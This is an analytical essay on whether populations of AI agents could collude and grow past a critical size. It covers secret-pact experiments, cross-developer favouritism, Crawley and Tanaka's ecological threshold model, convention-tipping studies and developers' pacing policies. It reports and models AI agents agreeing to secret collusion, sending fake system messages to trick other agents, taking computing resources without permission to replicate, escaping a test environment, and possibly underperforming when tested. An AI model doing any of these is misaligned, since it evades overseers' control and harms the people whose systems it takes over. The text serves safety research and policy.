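| Model that received the offer | Accepts private channel | Pact forms | Accepts shared hints | Pact forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 30% | 100% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 23% | 100% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 99% | 98% | 97% |
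| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | none | 0% | none |

Most of the pacts that GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 proposed failed because the two models usually chose Claude as a partner, and Claude always refused. This gives some support to the hope that models with different training will block each other's plots. But a real plotter could try another model after a refusal, and Gemini found a willing partner almost every time.

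Claude's refusals were also less principled than they look. It rejected even tools that were openly fair to all players, and it accepted the secret channel every time the researchers described it in neutral words, without saying that it was unfair. The study therefore shows that models from different developers will often agree to secret cooperation when somebody offers them the means. In July, agents found the means themselves, but no published experiment has yet tested whether rival companies' agents would both find the means and agree to cooperate secretly.

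Cassel and colleagues tested whether models from five developers treat other companies' models differently from their own. The study used seven situations, such as comforting a struggling agent or giving up a place in a queue for computing time. Claude and Gemini were more considerate towards models of their own family, while Grok was less considerate towards other copies of Grok. On average, a model's treatment of its own family and of others differed by up to 13 percentage points. Some agents that were refused a place in the queue tried to trick the other agent into giving way. One Gemini agent sent a Kimi agent a fake system message, but the models generally recognised such tricks.

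Models' preference for their own model family might make alliances across companies harder, but nobody has shown that considerate models are more likely to collude. Differences between models don't always prevent collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a study of AI agents that set prices, found that agents were worse at keeping prices high together if some were more patient than others or if they used incompatible algorithms. Differences in model size didn't have this effect. The larger model led and the smaller one followed, much as the July agents accepted work from a coordinator with a bigger budget.

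## Whether danger depends on the number of agents

Most of the controlled experiments on cooperation involved fewer than ten agents, while about 1,200 agents exchanged messages in July 2026. If the number of agents matters in itself, a developer could reach a critical point just by running more copies of a model it has already tested. Carlsmith's four definitions depend on what a set of AIs could do, however many there are.

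Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, define a critical point by population size. Their model describes misaligned agents that gain computing resources without permission and use them to add more agents. The population grows by itself when it is above a certain size and dwindles when it is below that size.

The idea comes from ecology. In 1932 the ecologists Allee and Bowen found that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. Some species depend so much on cooperation that a small population dies out where a larger one would grow. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect.

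### Growth without collaboration

Agents in the model can start new agents or recruit existing ones, and the method makes no difference. An added agent counts only after it can help add others. A controller and its subagents count as one agent if they act as one system. The population also loses agents, for example when people shut them down or their computing budgets run out.

| Symbol | Meaning |
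|---|---|
| N | Number of agents in the population |
| τ | Average time that an attempt to add agents takes |
| q | Chance that an attempt succeeds if one agent makes it alone |
| p(N) | Chance that an attempt succeeds if N agents make it together |
| κ | Average number of agents that a success adds for each agent that took part |
| μ | Share of its agents that the population loses in time τ |

If the agents work alone, they make N separate attempts in time τ. On average qN of these succeed and add κqN agents, while the population loses μN. This gives

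τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

where dN/dt is the rate at which N changes. The population grows only if κq is greater than μ, so each agent's chance of success must be more than μ/κ.

Suppose each success adds one agent (κ = 1) and the population loses a fifth of its agents in time τ (μ = 0.2). The population then grows only if each agent has more than a 20% chance of success. If the chance is 15%, a million agents will shrink in number at the same rate as ten. Similarly, an infection spreads only if each patient infects more than one other person on average, however many patients there are.

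### How collaboration creates a threshold

Now suppose that all N agents work on one joint attempt. If it succeeds, the population gains κ agents for every agent it already has, so

τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

The population grows if p(N) is more than μ/κ, which Crawley and Tanaka call p_crit. This condition does depend on N, because a larger group is more likely to succeed. They work out how much more likely as follows:

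1. An attempt is a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Searching one level deeper multiplies the work by B, the average number of branches.
2. Each extra level also solves the same fraction of the cases that have failed so far. It multiplies the chance of failure by e^(−ρ), where ρ measures how much the extra depth helps.
3. Multiplying the work by any factor therefore multiplies the chance of failure by that factor to the power −β, where β = ρ/ln B.
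4. The agents share the search without repeating one another's work, so the useful work is proportional to N.

If testers have measured a success rate of p_ref for a group of N_ref agents, the rate for a larger group is

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−β)

Crawley and Tanaka call β the collaboration gain. Doubling the size of the group multiplies its chance of failure by 2^(−β), so extra agents help more when β is higher.

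The critical population size, N_crit, is the size at which p(N) equals p_crit. Solving for it gives

N_crit = N_ref[(1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit)]^(1/β)

There is no such size if κ is μ or less, because the population then couldn't grow even if every attempt succeeded.

In the main example, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time, p_crit is 20% and β is 0.035. The bracketed term is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Raising it to the power 1/0.035 gives about 28.9, and multiplying by 16 gives a critical population size of about 463.

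The table shows what happens on either side of this number if κ is 1 and μ is 0.2.

| Agents | Chance of success | Average change in time τ |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | −10% |
| 100 | 15.6% | −4.4% |
| 463 | 20% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 22.1% | +2.1% |
| 10,000 | 28.2% | +8.2% |

The agents are equally capable in every row, and only their number differs.

### How easily the threshold moves

Small changes to the example move the threshold a long way, because the formula raises the bracket to a power of nearly 29.

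| Change to the example | Critical population size |
|---|---|
| None | About 463 |
| β is 0.07 instead of 0.035 | About 86 |
| β is 0.0175 | About 13,400 |
| p_crit is 25% instead of 20% | About 2,900 |
| p_ref is 15% instead of 10% | About 90 |

The last row shows that if a better model raises the success rate of 16 agents by five percentage points, a population of 100 goes from shrinking to growing. Crawley and Tanaka therefore want developers to estimate the threshold again for every new generation of models.

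They do not claim to know the threshold for any real system, or whether existing populations are near one. The only multi-agent results they could fit come from OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, in groups of 1, 4 and 16. On a test of exploiting known software flaws, β was between 0.025 and 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. With the other numbers from the example, that range would put the threshold between about 90 and 1,800. On a test of finding information online, β was between 0.11 and 0.33.

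Each fit uses only three points, and agents weren't asked to add other agents in either test. Crawley and Tanaka therefore treat the results as a check that the model isn't obviously wrong. They also cite Zhan and colleagues, who asked up to 1,024 agents to reproduce software and found that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of agents. This supports the general shape of the curve, at least for a task that agents can easily divide.

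### If the assumptions fail

The fourth step assumes that agents never duplicate work. Real teams often do, as the groups of nine that competed for the same resources did. Crawley and Tanaka try several alternatives, keeping the rest of the example the same:

- If useful work grows more slowly than the population, as N^0.72, the threshold rises to about 1,700.
- If a bottleneck, such as a shared message channel, makes useful work level off at around 1,500 agents, the threshold is about 550. But with β below about 0.026, no population of any size would grow.
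- If crowding makes useful work fall once there are more than 1,500 agents, only populations between about 760 and 2,600 grow. Larger ones shrink until they are back in that range.

They point out that agents could avoid the last problem by splitting into smaller groups or leaving some members idle.

μ is also constant in the model, so a group of 10,000 loses the same share of its agents as a group of 16. That seems doubtful, because a larger group leaves more traces. Suppose κ is 1 and the share lost is 20% for a group of 16, but rises by one percentage point each time the group doubles. The critical population size then rises from 463 to about 30,000. If the share rises by 1.5 points instead, there is no threshold, because losses always exceed additions. Better detection of large groups could therefore remove the danger. But large groups might also become better at hiding, which would make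 the threshold lower than the model predicts.

The assumption about resources matters even more. In the model, a success always adds agents in proportion to the group's size, as if computers were unlimited. Suppose instead that each success makes room for exactly 100 more agents, whatever the group's size. With μ still at 0.2, a group of 16 gains 10 agents on average and loses about 3, so it grows. A group of 463 gains 20 and loses about 93, so it shrinks. Both end up at around 74. This reverses the original result, in which small groups shrink and large ones grow.

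Which version is more realistic depends on what the agents gain access to. One stolen account might support a fixed number of agents, while a flaw in widely used software might let every agent find its own computer. Crawley and Tanaka say that κ should vary with N if resources become scarce. They offer the model as a way to think about such questions and don't claim that its predictions are precise.

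### Crossing the threshold and coming back

People may still be able to shrink a population that has passed its critical size. If they shut down 600 agents out of 1,000, the remaining 400 are below the threshold of 463 and will tend to dwindle. Better defences may also work without anyone removing agents directly. If they raise μ from 0.2 to 0.25, the threshold rises to about 2,900, and a population of 1,000 starts to shrink.

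The equation describes averages, but a joint attempt either succeeds or fails for everyone. So a population above the threshold may well die out, and one below it could survive through a lucky success. For example, with κ at 1 and μ at 0.2, a population of 1,000 has a 22% chance of growing to 1,800 and a 78% chance of falling to 800. It has about a 39% chance of failing four times in a row, which would leave around 410 agents.

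Recovery becomes harder as the population grows. At 10,000 agents, people would have to shut down more than 95% of them to get below 463. The point of no return would come when people can no longer remove agents faster than the population adds them, and the model has no formula for that. The model also doesn't cover how much harm the agents do. A population could grow for months and be only an expensive nuisance, or do something terrible while shrinking.

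The model begins with agents that are already misaligned and willing to work together, so it can't show whether adding more agents makes a population more likely to become that way.

### How a few agents can change the behaviour of many

Other experiments measure how many agents it takes to change what the rest do. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had language models play a naming game. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents each picked a name from a list. Both gained points if the names matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five turns but wasn't told that it belonged to a larger group.

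Groups of 24 agents soon settled on one name, and so did groups of up to 200. The researchers then added committed agents, which always used a different name. If there were enough of them, the whole group switched to that name. The share needed is called the critical mass.

*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in experiments where groups of agents settle on a name, the share of agents needed to overturn that choice ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model. In a similar experiment with people, it was 25%. Ashery and colleagues found that groups tend to drift towards certain names even when single agents have no preference, and that these names are harder to dislodge.

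Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, studied whether the critical mass depends on the size of the group. In small groups, the critical mass could rise or fall as agents were added, but it levelled off in large ones. Above a certain size, the effect of committed agents depends on their share of the group. If the critical mass is 10%, for example, it takes 100 committed agents to change a group of 1,000 and 1,000 to change a group of 10,000.

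In large groups, the share of agents needed to change the group's word depended heavily on the direction of the change. With one DeepSeek model, 3% of the agents could move the group from one word to another, but moving it back took more than 63%. Committed agents could sometimes do better by first persuading the group to adopt a third word that easily displaced the current one, and then moving it from there to the word they wanted. Fewer than 10% of the possible two-step routes needed less total effort than the direct change, but some reached words that no direct attempt could establish. A developer that tests only direct challenges may therefore think a group is more stable than it is.

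All the agents in these groups could meet each other, whereas real agents usually deal with only a few others. Passaro and colleagues tested the effect of limited contact by placing agents on networks. They replaced four language models with records of how each responds to every possible memory, which let them simulate up to 100,000 agents. They measured the critical mass in networks of 10,000 agents. The table gives the median for two kinds of network, one where a few agents have far more contacts than the rest and one where most agents have a similar number.

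| Position of the committed agents | Very unequal network | Nearly equal network |
|---|---|---|
| Most contacts | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Random | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Fewest contacts | 34.9% | 15.4% |

In the unequal network, about 260 well-placed agents could do what took 1,600 placed at random. Putting stubborn agents where many others will meet them is enough, and nobody has to hack or deceive the other agents. The busy coordinators of July 2026 held such positions.

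Limiting agents to a network of contacts had opposite effects on two models. For the names that groups of GPT-4o preferred, the median critical mass fell from 17% when every agent could meet every other to 12% when each had only four contacts. For Llama 3.1, it rose from 24% to 31%.

A threshold can also depend on how long people watch the group. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) simulated much simpler agents, which copy whatever most of their neighbours have recently done. When committed agents could move around the network, even small minorities of them usually won in the end. If real agents behaved like this, a group could seem stable in a short test but change later.

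### Whether larger groups are easier to unite

A group of agents can be too large to agree. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) discusses experiments by De Marzo and colleagues in which each agent saw the others' opinions. Agents running Llama 3 could reach a common opinion in groups of up to about 50, but not in larger ones. For more capable models, the limit was at least 1,000. Better models might therefore act together in much larger numbers.

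However, the outcome of the naming game can become more predictable as groups grow. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that small groups may settle on either of two words, but that groups above a certain size always choose the same one, if they agree at all. This threshold ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. In one case, a Llama model preferred one word when it answered alone, but groups of six or more settled on the other, so a test with five agents would not have revealed the change.

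These experiments measure changes of convention, and the agents had no reason to prefer one word over another. Agents lose nothing by switching names, but they may have to break their instructions to join an attack. Even if 3% of a group can persuade the rest to use a new word, the rest might still refuse to help them steal money.

*WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring harm. It simulated a financial market that mixed ordinary trading agents with harmful ones that spread misleading messages to push up a price. A run counted as a collapse if the messages both reached a large part of the market and severely disrupted prices or trading.

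| Agents in the market | Harmful share at which half the runs collapsed | Number of harmful agents |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7% | About 5 |
| 2,000 | 2.2% | About 44 |

Larger markets were vulnerable to a smaller share of harmful agents, but a fixed number of harmful agents did less damage as the market grew. If the trend continued to 10,000 agents, five times the largest market in the table, about 150 harmful agents would give an even chance of collapse.

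The market also collapsed more easily when messages could reach more agents, but making each agent more inclined to follow the crowd had little effect. As in the naming game, it matters a great deal whom the agents can reach. But Zhang and colleagues chose the cut-offs that define a collapse and decided in advance which agents were harmful. Their results don't show how often real agents would behave this way.

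### Testing 16 agents and running 10,000

OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at the same time on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. The published results that Crawley and Tanaka found for OpenAI's agents on cybersecurity tasks cover groups of at most 16. The two tasks are very different, but the gap in group size is still large. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a group of 16 would shrink by 10% in time τ and pass a safety test, while a group of 10,000 would grow by 8%.

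The threshold is hard to estimate from small groups. Suppose testers run a group of 16 agents a hundred times and see ten successes. The true success rate could easily be anywhere from about 5.5% to 17.5%. Even if the testers knew β and p_crit exactly, the critical population size could be anywhere from about 40 to 1,900.

Crawley and Tanaka propose two remedies. One is ecological red teaming, in which testers look for ways a population could start to grow. The other is population pacing, in which developers would run larger and larger groups in a controlled environment, measure how their success rate changes, and keep the number in use below the estimated threshold.

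In the example, this should work quite well. As testers doubled the group from 16 agents, they would see its success rate rise from 10% to 12%, 14%, 16% and 18%, and they could stop at 256 agents, before it reached 20%. This rise is much more gradual than the jump that Yudkowsky expects between a weak AI and one that can take over. Testing larger groups of the same model also seems to be better preparation than testing weaker models, since the individual agents stay the same.

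But testers need to know where to stop. The critical success rate, p_crit, is μ/κ, which depends on how quickly people outside the laboratory find and remove agents, and on how many computers a successful group could use. Testers can't measure either in a sealed environment. If defenders are slower than the testers assume, and p_crit is really 15%, the threshold is about 82 agents, and the testers would already have passed it when they doubled the group from 64 to 128.

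The test also has to stay contained, which the one in July did not. A group that recognises a test might deliberately underperform, which would make its measured success rate too low and the estimated threshold too high.

### Limits on models and limits on numbers

Developers' safety rules mostly concern what a model can do, and they don't usually become stricter when more copies run. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 summary of the company's main safety policy, describes two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. "Covered systems" that reach High must have certain safeguards. The summary lists AI's ability to copy itself and adapt only as an area for further research.

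In September 2026, OpenAI applied the Critical level to a model, Astra, for the first time. Its *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This description of the model's ability would apply equally to one copy or 10,000.

After the July incident, OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out new rules for isolating and monitoring agents. The rules require monitoring during training and tests that involve tools if the model is at least as capable as Sol. Staff should pause an activity if they can't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes of an alert. The rules don't limit the number of agents, but they could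 make a population less likely to grow, because pausing agents sooner raises μ and separating them from one another lowers β.

The word "system" could be read broadly enough for a company to treat a team of 10,000 agents as one system and test it as a whole. But a policy worded this way protects people only if someone runs the test at full size, which is expensive.

Anthropic has a similar voluntary policy. The April 2026 version clarified that Anthropic may pause development whenever it thinks this is appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require it. It could do so if it became worried about the number of agents, though this is much weaker than a rule about when to pause.

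Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called in September for companies to slow the rate at which they make models more capable. One of his reasons was the July incident. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed three steps:

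1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

In November, Amodei added an outline for legislation that includes "speed limits" on AI improving itself.

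More capable agents have a lower critical population size, so slower progress would keep that size from falling as quickly. But this wouldn't be enough by itself, because a developer could still reach the critical size by running more agents. If a developer that now runs 100 agents expanded 4.6-fold in a year, as Epoch AI estimates the world's capacity for agents did, it would have 460, almost exactly the threshold in the example, even if its model had not improved. Crawley and Tanaka therefore present population pacing as an addition to Amodei's proposal.

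In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agrees that competition makes the risks worse but questions whether the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic is ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The same objection applies to population pacing if each company estimates its own threshold, because a higher estimate lets it run more agents. Outside evaluators with the access that Amodei describes could at least check how many agents a company runs and how it set its limit.

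Limits on each company may also fail to keep the total number of agents below the critical size. Suppose that size is 463 and four developers each keep their fleets to 200 agents. Each developer is well below the threshold, but their combined 800 agents exceed it if they can collaborate across companies. No developer would have broken a rule, and a regulator would notice the problem only by counting all four fleets and checking whether the agents could communicate with each other.
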